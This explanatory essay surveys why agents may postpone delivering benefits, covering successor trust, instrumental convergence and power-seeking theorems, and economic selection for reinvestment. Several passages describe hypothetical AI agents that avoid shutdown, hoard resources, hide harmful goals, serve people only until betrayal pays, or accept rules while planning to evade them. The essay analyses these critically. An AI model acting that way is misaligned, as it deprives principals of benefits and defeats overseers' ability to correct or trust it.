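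Let $b_n$ be the probability that agent $n$ or a later agent presses, and suppose that $b_n$ is below 1 for some agent. Then $b_{n+1}$ is also below 1, because it covers one agent fewer. Agent $n$ must therefore press, which makes $b_n$ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every $b_n$ is 1, and no agent is obliged to press. The oracle can assign probability 1 to a press even if nobody ever presses. Each of its answers has to agree with the next one, but the sequence of agents never ends, so there is no last answer that has to agree with whether anyone actually pressed.

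So avoiding the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem is not enough to make an agent deliver benefits. Both versions involve an endless chain of beliefs, each of which depends on the next.

### Counting down

The most direct remedy is to make the chain of successors end. Fallenstein and Soares describe a method from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work that starts with ZFC as $T_0$. $T_1$ adds the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, $T_2$ does the same for $T_1$, and so on. An agent using $T_7$ can then trust a successor using $T_6$, which can trust one using $T_5$. After seven rewrites, the agent is down to $T_0$ and can't justify another by this method.

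Fallenstein and Soares consider this unsatisfactory for an agent that should go on improving itself, but it does get the button pressed. The first seven agents may wait, but the eighth has $T_0$ and can't prove that any later agent will press the button, so it presses the button itself.

The countdown is an example of a well-founded order, a ranking that no one can keep moving down forever. If every successor must rank below its predecessor, the chain of successors must end with an agent that can't leave the job to anyone else. The first agent doesn't need to know how long the chain will be. It could hold a rank above all the whole numbers and let its successor choose any whole number to count down from, and the count would still reach zero.

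This guarantees delivery but doesn't limit how long it takes. An agent allowed to hand the job on seven times could just as well have started with permission to do so seven million times, and this objective gives it no reason to prefer the smaller number. If the reward also grew with time, the successor would want to choose the largest whole number, which doesn't exist.

A line of agents that is known to be finite has a built-in countdown. If there are 1,000 agents and they all know it, the last one must press the button, so the others can correctly leave it to a later agent. Their trust is now justified, but the principal may still have to wait until step 1,000.

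### Weaker forms of trust

Fallenstein's 2013 note on joint work with Christiano shows that an endless line of agents can use sound theories if the agents trust one another about fewer things. Each theory $T_n$ is ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom that if $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then $T_{n+1}$ is consistent. For any particular $n$, the agent can check that $n$ does not encode such a proof and conclude that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent. Ordinary arithmetic can't prove that no $n$ encodes such a proof, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. All the theories are sound, assuming that ZFC is consistent.

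Consistency is a weaker property than soundness, but knowing that a successor's theory is consistent is enough to trust its proofs of claims of the form "X never happens". If such a claim were false, X would happen at some step, and the successor's theory could prove this by a finite calculation, contradicting its proof that X never happens. The predecessor has proved that the theory contains no contradiction, so the claim must be true. Fallenstein gives the goal "do not destroy the world" as an example.

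"Somebody presses the button at some time" is a different kind of claim. If it is false, no finite calculation can show that, because at every step the press could still be to come. An agent in this series therefore can't rely on a successor's proof of it, so it takes the default action and presses the button. It can rely on a proof that somebody will press by step 1,000, because a finite calculation can check that. The press would then happen, because the theories are sound.

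Weaver proposes another kind of limited trust. He adds to a theory the notion of an assertible statement, meaning one that has a perfect justification. The enlarged theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. It avoids Löb's theorem because it has no general principle that assertible statements are true. The machine with the assistant could then act once it learns that its statement is assertible, without seeing the proof.

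Weaver also proves that if the original theory is sound, the enlarged one never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible. If every agent waited because it had proved "a later agent presses" to be assertible, no agent would press and the statement would be false, which the theorem rules out. At least one agent must therefore fail to find such a proof, and it will press the button. But the theorem gives no limit on how far down the line that agent is.

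Discounting helps more, because it turns a claim about the endless future into one that a finite check could refute. Suppose that once somebody presses, the principal receives 1 unit at every step, and that each step of delay reduces the weight of a unit by 10%. All the steps together are then worth 10 units. Now consider the claim that never pressing is at least as good as pressing now. After seven steps, pressing now has delivered about 5.2 units and never pressing has delivered nothing. Even if never pressing somehow yielded the full unit at every later step, those steps would be worth only about 4.8 units, so seven steps are enough to refute the claim. Without discounting, no finite number of steps would be enough, because the possible later benefits would always be unlimited.

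Fallenstein and Soares outline a general version of this. The benefit at each step must have an upper limit, the discount factors must add up to a finite total, and a computer must be able to calculate the benefits, the factors and their total exactly, as fractions. An agent can then trust what its successor proves when comparing discounted plans. They say, without giving details, that this would let the agent justify handing over to such a successor. Ramsey's objection to discounting still applies, because the method gives less weight to the people at later steps.

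### Successors that might fail

Real successors are not perfectly reliable, and a little doubt about them is enough to make an agent press the button itself. Suppose each handover carries a 1% chance that something goes wrong and no later agent can ever press. Pressing now is worth 1, while leaving the job to even the best successors is worth at most 0.99, so the first agent presses. The agent must also press in the reflective-oracle version, because the probability of a later press is now below 1. Both results would hold even if the chance of failure were one in a billion.

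The chance of failure discourages waiting only if later agents can't repair the failure. If each agent has only an independent 1% chance of missing its turn, the next one can press instead. In an endless line of agents that all intend to press, the probability that every one misses is zero, so waiting again seems to be without risk.

A small saving in effort can also outweigh a small doubt about successors. Suppose leaving the job to a successor saves the agent effort worth 0.02 units. An agent that expects its successor to press gets 0.99 + 0.02 = 1.01 by waiting, against 1 for pressing. If all the agents expect this, none of them presses. An agent does better if it correctly predicts what every successor will do. If the next press is three handovers away, waiting is worth only 0.99³ + 0.02, or about 0.99, so the agent presses. Doubt about successors therefore helps most when the agent also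 counts the handovers it is relying on.

### Making the present agent indispensable

Halpern and Moses found a remedy while working on a problem in which a sender wants to get one bit of information to a receiver without sending more messages than necessary. A natural rule is to send the bit unless the sender knows that the receiver will eventually get it. No sender can follow this rule, even on a perfectly reliable line. If the sender is going to send the bit, it knows that the bit will arrive, so it should not send it. If it is never going to send the bit, it does not know that the bit will arrive, so it should send it. The rule appeared in a draft of a textbook that Halpern and Moses wrote with two colleagues, and several months passed before they noticed the problem.

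The replacement rule has the sender transmit the bit unless it would arrive even if the sender skipped this round. On a reliable line, the sender then sends exactly one message. But some lines guarantee delivery only if the sender repeats the message infinitely often. On such a line, no single message is necessary, because infinitely many remain after skipping one. A sender that would otherwise transmit in every round can therefore always skip the current one, which brings back the procrastinator's paradox.

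Halpern and Moses solve this by changing what the sender would do after skipping a round. Their sender transmits in the first round, and in each later round only if it transmitted in the previous one. It still sends a message every round, but if it ever skipped a round, it would never send again, so every message is now necessary.

The agents with the button could adopt a similar rule, under which nobody presses once the first agent has let its turn pass. Agent 1 would then know that the job was up to it alone, and would press. Halpern and Moses remark that people are unlikely to believe that they would follow such a rule about the dishes, whereas a designer can program it into a machine. The drawback is that later agents no longer serve as backups, so if agent 1 breaks down before it can press, the button will never be pressed, however many of its successors still work.

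### Recent work on trusting successors

The general logical problem remains open. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own reasoning, and offers two replacements. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a reasoner might be able to trust itself if it revises estimates in response to informal arguments instead of proving theorems. That proposal is still too vague to test on the button problem, but the failure of Christiano's earlier probabilistic system is a reason to require that test.

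Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of choice instead of proof: an agent trusts a successor if it would not prefer to modify that successor, given the chance. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. They prove that a version that chooses a whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for any policy that includes self-modification, another policy does the same things without it. The proof assumes that success depends only on what a policy does and not on how the agent thinks.

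Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation makes all the choices, so no agent really has to trust another. In their other version, the agent chooses one action at a time, and they must also assume that it is not stuck in a pattern of badly coordinated choices. For example, suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it does better to choose red now, so it can end up with $5 instead of $10.

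The line of agents can fall into a similar trap if each agent chooses one action at a time. An agent that is certain a later agent will press has no preference between pressing and waiting, and the theorem doesn't break that tie because it concerns whether the agent would want to modify itself. An agent that compares whole policies will reject "nobody ever presses", just as a single agent would reject "always wait".

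These theorems also assume a good deal of foresight. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* finds that when an agent is wrong about its own future choices, the error carries over into the guarantee without growing. The guarantee becomes exact only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

Other researchers have studied how to check a successor before letting it take over. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring a proof for every change a program makes to itself, much as in Fallenstein and Soares's design, and argues that progress in software verification and language models makes this approach worth revisiting. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study an automatic gate that must accept or reject each proposed new version. They prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject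 everything else. For any gate, one can write a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. The result still holds if the gate can use randomness and err up to a third of the time.

A gate can be exact if it evaluates only a finite list of candidates on what they do within a fixed number of steps. But Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which each new version scores higher than the last within those steps while its true score falls. A gate for fund managers could fail this way if its test ran for 1,000 steps and rewarded growth. It could not distinguish a manager that delivers at step 1,001 from one that never delivers, and it could approve a long line of successors, each growing the fund faster than the last and delivering later.

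## Whether agents that seek resources ever spend them

Many people expect capable AI agents to gather resources whatever their goals are, and a line of managers who grow a fund ever faster and deliver ever later would fit that expectation. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These included a drive to acquire resources and a drive to use them efficiently, and an agent that gathered resources forever without spending any would show only the drive to acquire.

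Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because these would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal (what it values for its own sake) across a wide range of goals and situations. His examples are survival, unchanged goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He expected agents to spend the resources they gather, predicting that they would pursue these aims and use the results to achieve their final goals.

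### From gathering to never delivering

A principal needs to know whether and when an agent will deliver benefits, and the thesis that agents will acquire resources doesn't settle either question. Showing that agents will acquire resources before they deliver takes extra premises, and showing that they will never deliver takes still more.

An agent will acquire resources if they help with its goal, if they are worth more to it than what it gives up to get them, and if nothing else it cares about stands in the way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates the claim that resources would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue them. More money would help its author, the philosopher David Thorstad, with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Bostrom also accepts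 that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, or whose competitors already hold everything within reach.

An agent will acquire resources first and deliver benefits later only if the two activities compete for the same resources and the delay increases the benefit by more than discounting reduces it. Even then, the agent may do both at once, as it does with the 100-unit fund when benefits are logarithmic.

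An agent that seeks resources will never deliver only if one of the causes described at the beginning is also present: no delivery date is best, waiting already satisfies the objective, the agent wrongly relies on its successors, or the objective leaves delivery out. The instrumental convergence thesis doesn't imply any of these. If anything, it gives us reason to doubt that agents would gather resources forever, because a resource valued only as a means has no value to an agent that never uses it.

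Bostrom gives an example of unlimited gathering, in which an agent launches self-reproducing space probes that each bring in more resources. Discounting the future would not make the agent stop eventually, because it shrinks the value of the resources a late launch uses by the same factor as the value of those it brings in. Suppose a probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings in 3 units ten years later. At a 5% annual discount rate, the 3 units are worth about 1.8 on the launch date, so a launch is worthwhile this year and will still be worthwhile in a million years. At a rate above about 11.6%, the agent would never launch the first probe.

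If an agent can deliver only once and the benefits are proportional to its stock of resources, it should deliver when the stock's growth rate falls to the agent's discount rate. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within the agent's reach grows at most with the cube of time. A stock that grows as $t^3$ has a yearly growth rate of $3/t$, which falls to 5% in year 60, so an agent with a 5% discount rate should deliver then. It could go on launching probes after that, so discounting can end the wait for delivery without ending the gathering. With no discounting, the agent would wait until it could gather nothing more. On Bostrom's account, that happens when the accelerating expansion of the universe has carried all the remaining matter out of reach.

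Bostrom also imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. If checking uses up nothing of value, the agent never has a reason to stop, but even a tiny loss gives it one. Suppose the chance of an unnoticed mistake is 1%, each check removes nine tenths of the remaining chance, and each check uses up 0.01% of the value of the paperclips. The first check gains 0.9% of that value, the second gains 0.09% and a third would gain only 0.009%, so the agent checks twice. Endless checking that uses up nothing of value harms the customer only if the agent does it before handing over the paperclips, because they then never arrive.

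### Resources that count only once the agent spends them

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model to test Omohundro's argument. The model's universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent assigns resources to regions and acts in them, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of the regions, so resources left over at the end add nothing.

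Benson-Tilsen and Soares base their proof on the "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point yields extra. Building solar panels is an example, since it takes energy but the panels later return more. Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it ever could without those resources. They prove that every best strategy then takes resources from the region. The result also holds if the agent cares about the region, provided the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

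The Bit Universe is a toy example with regions made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain 1 unit of energy, or spend 1 unit to change a 0 into a 1. It can do each of these once per step in each region. Suppose people live in region H, which has four bits, and the agent cares only about the number of 1s in region A, which starts with four 0s. If the agent leaves H alone, it has to burn two bits in A to change the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns all four bits in H, it can change all four in A and score 4.

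This agent takes everything from H and spends it all. The model therefore supports the claim that agents acquire resources, but not that they acquire them before they deliver. The agent could burn four bits over four steps and then spend the energy over the next four, or spend each unit as soon as it had one. Both plans end with four 1s, so the agent has no preference between them.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes the agent as adding up utility over time, whereas in the original only the final state counts. If the 1s are counted at the end of each of ten steps and added together, the agent earns 30 by spending as it goes and 18 by gathering first. An agent that scored its plans this way would therefore deliver as early as it could.

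The model also can't produce an agent that never delivers, because every strategy has to end with an action called HALT and all the sets in the model are finite. There are then only finitely many final states, so one of them is best and some finite strategy reaches it. If the bits in H doubled at every step and A had unlimited room for 1s, the agent could always do better by halting later, as with the button whose benefit grows for ever.

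Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent with no concern for people would strip their region of resources unless doing so used more resources than it gained. Thorstad replies that designers choose how much weight the agent gives to each region. If they give the human region, H, a large weight, the same theorems imply that the agent will move resources into it. That is a fair reply to the claim that people necessarily lose out, but a large weight isn't enough for the agent to deliver what people want. In the Bit Universe, an agent that cares about H will set as many of H's bits as it can to 1, even if the people who live there would prefer another pattern.

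### Keeping options open

Other researchers have tried to show that seeking power is the best course for most goals, without assuming regions or resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study an agent in a Markov decision process with finitely many states, each of which gives some reward. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there,

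$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right],$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best value achievable from state $s$ under the reward function $R$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the average runs over many possible reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect.

Suppose an agent must choose between two corridors. The left corridor leads to one room and the right corridor leads to three. Once the agent enters a room, it stays there forever. If the reward in each place is a random number between 0 and 1, the left corridor has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and the right corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three.

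How often the right door is better depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is close to 0, the agent cares only about the reward in the corridor, so each door is better half the time. The right door is better 53% of the time at a $\gamma$ of 0.1, 68% at 0.5 and 75% at 0.9, and the figure barely rises further as $\gamma$ approaches 1. More patient agents are therefore more likely to choose the door with more options. Whichever door it takes, the agent enters the best available room on its next move and stays there, giving up its other options.

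Turner and colleagues prove a general version by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If one action leads to options that include a copy of the options another action leads to, then under certain conditions at least as many reassignments favour the first action as the second. This holds at every discount factor, and for discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, strictly more reassignments can favour the first action. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* notes that there is no such tendency at a discount factor of 0 when rewards are independent and drawn from the same distribution.

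Real environments seldom contain exact copies, so Turner and colleagues also prove a result that needs less symmetry. It covers only agents that maximise average reward, and compares the places where they can end up. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown because a shutdown state is a single place they can never leave. But a finite delay never changes average reward, as Hutter pointed out, so the theorem does not cover how long an agent takes to get where it ends up.

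None of these theorems is about accumulating resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, with a discount factor close to 1, optimal agents tend to seek power by accumulating resources at the expense of others. Even seeking power as they define it isn't always best for most goals, and they give an example in which it is a detour. This can happen because power is an average over goals, and a few goals can dominate it. Suppose one place is worth 100 under one goal in ten and nothing under the rest, while another is worth 1 under every goal. The first has ten times the average value but is the better choice for only a tenth of the goals.

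The theorems also don't give an agent a reason to wait forever. They assume finitely many states, and in that setting a best policy exists at every discount factor below 1. A fund that can grow without limit needs infinitely many states, one for each size. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later extended the work to agents that don't act optimally, which brings it closer to real systems but doesn't address when an agent delivers benefits.

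### How much the theorems establish

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* accepts that Turner and colleagues may have given a reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown, but denies that avoiding shutdown leads them to accumulate resources. An agent can survive without accumulating anything. For example, a trustee who wanted the 100-unit fund to last forever could pay out all of its 5% growth each year and keep it at 100 units.

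One could try to fill the gap by arguing that more resources keep more of an agent's options open, or let it stop people from closing them. Thorstad replies, citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that taking power away from people may itself close options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad adds that an agent can value its options without valuing them above everything else.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, asks what an agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. By Thorstad's account, Gallow finds that such an agent tends to keep its options open, preserve its present desires and leave less of the future to chance. Gathering resources isn't on the list. One objection is that resources are mostly useful for later choices, so the case for gathering them is weakest in a model with only one choice. The tendency to keep options open still gives an agent a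 reason to delay, because it can hand over a fund later but usually can't take one back. That reason applies only if the agent might later want to do something else with the money. An agent that is certain of its goal and knows the best time to deliver gains nothing from keeping other options open.

Thorstad objects to counting options through a thought experiment in which the single shutdown state is replaced by Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland has more options than the rest of the world, so by Turner and colleagues' theorem most reward functions favour going there. In the example with the doors, if the left corridor led to ten rooms where the agent counts sheep, and the rewards in all the rooms were independent, a very patient agent would choose the left door 77% of the time. If the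 agent valued all ten equally, they would count as one room and the figure would return to 25%. Therefore, either designers could make agents harmless by adding options, or the number of options is a poor guide to what agents do.

A related objection is that a possible reassignment of rewards may not be a likely one. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had them. Similarly, if designers have trained an agent to deliver benefits to a principal, the number of other objectives that would favour gathering resources doesn't show how likely the agent is to have one of them. Estimating that likelihood requires knowing how the training works and how often it goes wrong.

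Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events that always ends in an outcome, so it can't gather resources forever. It has more power at one point in the tree than at another if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the outcomes. If the range is wider in every direction, as it might be with more money, an agent with any preferences at all will choose the more powerful position. Gallow warns that on some definitions it is trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that his result has consequences, since such an agent will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the better position.

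In most real choices, the range widens in some directions and narrows in others, so no single ranking of the positions holds for every goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the others equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, which gives it a 100% chance of an outcome it likes instead of 83%. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 50% chance instead of 33%. Without knowing an agent's goal, we can't predict which position it will seek.

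Tarsney thinks the thesis is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be attractive to an agent with almost any goal. An agent that had it would also have no reason to gather more resources, because it could already bring about whatever it wanted.

### Waiting to learn the goal

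An agent has a particularly good reason to gather resources before spending them if it doesn't yet know what they are for. A comment on *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* suggests that an agent with a single goal might seek power for this kind of reason, because power would help it deal with unforeseen circumstances, as money does for people.

Stuart Armstrong's pure resource-gathering agent is the extreme case. Its utility is $u = Xv$, where $v$ is some quantity in the world and $X$ is either 1 or −1. The agent considers the two values equally likely and will learn the true one tomorrow. Until then it has no reason to change $v$, since increasing $v$ is as likely to lower its utility as to raise it. But it does have a reason to gain the ability to change $v$ once it knows $X$. Even this agent prefers some resources to others, so if a committee sets $v$, the agent would rather chair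 the committee than own a gold mine.

This agent stops waiting when it learns $X$. An agent that manages money for people may have some idea of what they want but have to wait years to be sure. Suppose the 100-unit fund grows at 5% and the discount rate is 6%, so an agent that knew what the principal wanted would deliver today. Suppose also that there are two ways to spend the money, one that does as much good as the amount spent and one that does as much harm, and the agent is unsure which is which. If it has confidence $p$ in its best guess, spending everything now is worth $100(2p-1)$. Waiting $T$ years to find out for certain is worth $100e^{-0.01T}$.

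| Confidence in best guess | Value of spending now | Longest worthwhile wait for certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | no limit |
| 60% | 20 | 161 years |
| 90% | 80 | 22 years |
| 99% | 98 | 2 years |

Uncertainty about what people want can make an agent accumulate resources for a century or more, even if its discount rate would otherwise make it deliver immediately. But the longest worthwhile wait shrinks quickly as the agent becomes more confident about this.

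Evidence usually arrives gradually. If the agent starts at 50% and each year makes an observation that points the right way 80% of the time, its best rule is to spend once the observations on one side outnumber those on the other by four. This takes six or seven years on average, and the agent then makes the right choice more than 99% of the time. It stops there because each year's delay loses about 1% of the value, which by then is more than further evidence would add.

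If the agent lost nothing by waiting, it would have no such reason to stop and could always justify one more observation. Tarsney notes that free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can ignore it. Bostrom makes the related point that in standard models information never has negative value, and has none if it couldn't affect any decision. With a 3% discount rate, the agent in the example would keep waiting even after it knew exactly what the principal wanted, so uncertainty would no longer be the reason for the delay.

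If the agent will never learn anything more about $X$, waiting and spending are both worth nothing, so its objective gives it no reason to do either. This is true only when the two possibilities are exactly balanced. At 51% confidence, spending the fund now is worth 2 units, so the agent should spend it if no further evidence is coming.

Armstrong's agent is also unusual because nothing it could do is good under both possible goals. An agent that is unsure what a real person wants can usually find something that is good either way. A principal who might want her house warmer or cooler wants food in both cases, and the agent can deliver the food while it waits to find out about the heating. She also knows which temperature she prefers, so the agent could ask her, or give her the money and let her choose. If an agent says it is accumulating resources because it doesn't know what its principal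 wants, it should be able to explain why it can't ask the principal or hand over the money.

Armstrong wondered whether designers could use a pure gatherer's score to restrain an ordinary agent. The agent would pursue its own goal while keeping low the score a pure gatherer would get in its place. This would favour paying out if the agent were a fund manager, since a gatherer has no use for money that has gone to the principal. However, it would also penalise saving that benefits the principal. Armstrong did not develop the idea.

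### Late service and service to another goal

An agent that gathers resources and then spends them may still deliver nothing to the people it serves, because it may spend them on something else. The agent in the Bit Universe that cares only about region A spends all its resources on A without waste, and the people in region H lose everything. Making such an agent less patient would only make it spend their resources on A sooner.

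Training can accidentally produce an agent that gathers resources without using them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. It came to value collecting keys as well as opening chests, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Researchers trained another agent to harvest trees where trees were abundant, and in new environments it kept cutting them down as fast as it could, causing deforestation. Its fault is the opposite of hoarding, since it uses up the trees that later harvests depend on.

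Thorstad thinks more capable systems are less likely to make such mistakes. When he suggested collecting only keys, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, replied that hoarding keys without using them would be counterproductive. This shows that the model understood the point of the game, but an agent can describe a goal correctly and still pursue another one. Thorstad acknowledges that an agent with harmful goals would have a reason to hide them.

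A record of benefiting people doesn't show that an agent will keep doing so, either. Bostrom points out that promoting people's welfare may be the best way for an agent to gather resources for some unrelated goal, such as calculating digits of pi. The agent would then treat people well until treating them badly produced more digits.

A deadline is a poor way to tell an agent that serves its principal from one that is saving for paperclips, because both have reason to object to it. The first may be able to do more for the principal by delivering later, and the second loses the whole fund whatever the date.

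A binding rule about who may receive the money better separates an agent that will serve its principal late from one that is saving for paperclips. Suppose the rule says that only the principal may ever benefit from the fund, but sets no date. The agent that will serve her late can accept this without changing its plans, while the other would have to give up the paperclips it was saving for. The paperclip agent might still accept the rule if it expected to get around it later, or if accepting would give it control of a larger fund that the rule didn't cover. And even an agent that sincerely keeps the fund for the principal may never deliver it, if every delivery date is worse than some later one.

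## Competition that favours agents who reinvest

Even an agent that delivers benefits on time can grow more slowly than agents that don't. Suppose two funds each start with 100 units and earn 5% a year. The first pays out 1% of its assets every year, so it grows at 4%, while the second pays out nothing and grows at 5%.

| After | Paying fund's share of all capital | Yearly payments as a share of all capital |
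|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 0.5% |
| 100 years | 27% | 0.27% |
| 200 years | 12% | 0.12% |
| 500 years | 0.7% | 0.007% |

Neither fund changes its policy, but the share of capital that reaches anybody falls towards zero.

The paying fund's principal may not mind its shrinking share. Over the first century she receives about 1,340 units, and her yearly payment rises from 1 unit to about 55. But the shrinking share hurts her if she has to bid against the other fund for something in fixed supply, such as land, or if the other fund's growth lowers the return on hers.

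### The most patient household

Ramsey expected that if some families discounted the future less than others, society would divide into two classes, with the thrifty at bliss and everyone else at the subsistence level. Becker (1980) proved a version of this conjecture in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. In his model, households live for ever, work for wages and cannot borrow against future wages. Each has a constant discount rate, and the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. In the steady state, the household with the lowest discount rate owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

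A household in this model saves while the return is above its discount rate and consumes its capital when the return is below that rate. Suppose two households have discount rates of 2% and 4%, and the return starts at 5%. Both save at first, and their saving pushes the return down. When the return drops below 4%, the less patient household starts consuming its capital, while the other keeps saving until the return reaches 2%.

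Diminishing returns ruin the less patient household rather than protecting it. At a constant 5%, both households would have grown richer for ever, but Hayashi notes that when the return falls as capital accumulates, all but the most patient household lose out. Similarly, if the return drops below 1%, the paying fund shrinks while the other fund still grows.

The patient household that wins in Becker's model does consume, however. Once the return has fallen to 2%, it has no reason to save more, so it spends everything its capital earns. Competition in this model therefore selects for patient agents, but not for agents that never deliver benefits.

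A fund that never delivers can still benefit people as long as production needs workers. Suppose a fund owns all the seed in the grain community and always resows everything it earns. In a competitive market, half the harvest would go to the fund for its seed and half to the workers. The fund's stock then settles at 100 units, the golden-rule level, and the harvest is 200. The fund resows 100 and the workers eat the other 100, which is the most the community can sustainably eat, but the fund's own principal gets nothing.

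Becker's result also depends on a fixed set of households. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin let new households keep arriving with no capital, and find that less patient households can then hold some capital permanently. Because the newcomers lower the average, capital per head stays constant only if existing households keep getting richer. The return on capital must therefore stay above the lowest discount rate, and may stay above some of the others too.

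### Investors and firms that survive

When returns are uncertain, an investor also needs good forecasts. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied a market of investors who differ in patience, beliefs and attitude to risk. They assume complete markets, in which investors can trade claims on every possible future event, and their main results need a ceiling on the economy's total resources. A companion paper, *The Market Organism* (2006), works out the case in which chance events are independent and their probabilities never change. Each investor $i$ then has a survival index

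$$s_i = \ln\beta_i - \sum_e p_e \ln\frac{p_e}{q_{i,e}},$$

where $\beta_i$ is her discount factor, $p_e$ is the true probability of event $e$, and $q_{i,e}$ is her estimate of it. The sum is zero if her beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. If her index is below the highest in the market, her consumption shrinks to zero. Her attitude to risk makes no difference.

For example, suppose a fair coin decides each year which of two assets pays. One investor knows the odds and has a discount factor of 0.95, while another thinks heads comes up 60% of the time but has a discount factor of 0.98. Their indices are −0.051 and −0.041, so the more patient investor ends up with everything despite her mistake. If both have logarithmic utility, the better-informed investor's consumption falls relative to the other's by about 1% a year, the same pace as in the two-fund example. If the more patient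 investor had thought heads came up 65% of the time, her index would have been −0.067 and the better-informed investor would have ended up with everything instead.

Blume and Easley warn that the result can fail if the economy grows too quickly, and a fund compounding at 5% for ever would need such an economy. The result can also fail when markets are incomplete. In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), they describe over-optimistic investors who bid up the price of an asset until well-informed investors rationally save less and consume more. The well-informed investors then lose their wealth to the over-optimistic ones.

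The problem is worse for firms because paying their owners can make them fail. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, report a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms with uncertain earnings. A firm that maximises the expected discounted value of its dividends will almost surely fail in finite time, whereas other policies give it some chance of surviving for ever. The dividend-maximising policy caps the firm's reserves, so a long enough run of losses will exhaust them.

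Suppose a firm has 3 units in reserve. Each year it has a 60% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 40% chance of losing 1, and it closes if the reserve reaches zero. If it pays out everything above 3 units, it is certain to close eventually, but on average it lasts about 21 years and pays its owners about 7 units in total. If it never pays anything, it has a 70% chance of lasting forever. Among firms following these two policies, nearly all those that survived a few centuries would never have paid a dividend. A principal who took a firm's age as evidence that it serves its owners would be wrong, because the older a firm was, the more likely it would be to have paid them nothing.

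### Colonists selected for speed

The economist Robin Hanson carried this reasoning to its limit in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which models a wave of settlers spreading between the stars. Each colony grows for a while and then launches ships to found further colonies. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled stars, so the first settlers to reach a star take it. He also assumes that settlers' values vary, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the process has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the frontier.

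If settlers at the frontier could regularly increase in number, some of them could accept slower growth in exchange for faster travel, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This stops only when no such trade is left. By then, on average, only one of the seeds a frontier colony launches survives to settle another star. A colony that launches a million seeds loses an average of 999,999 of them, and its resources have gone into speed.

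Hanson also finds that these settlers have "infinite patience" for investments that leave their descendants no further behind the frontier, however late the returns come. Colonists who fall behind inherit the same values, so they rush to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

This argument is reasoned from assumptions and has not been tested, because no space colonies exist. Hanson acknowledges that he left out both coordination between colonies and slower waves of settlers with other values. *Space races* points out that his model has many generations because each journey is short. If ships could travel directly to distant galaxies, selection would have few generations in which to act, although competition within a civilisation might still favour speed.

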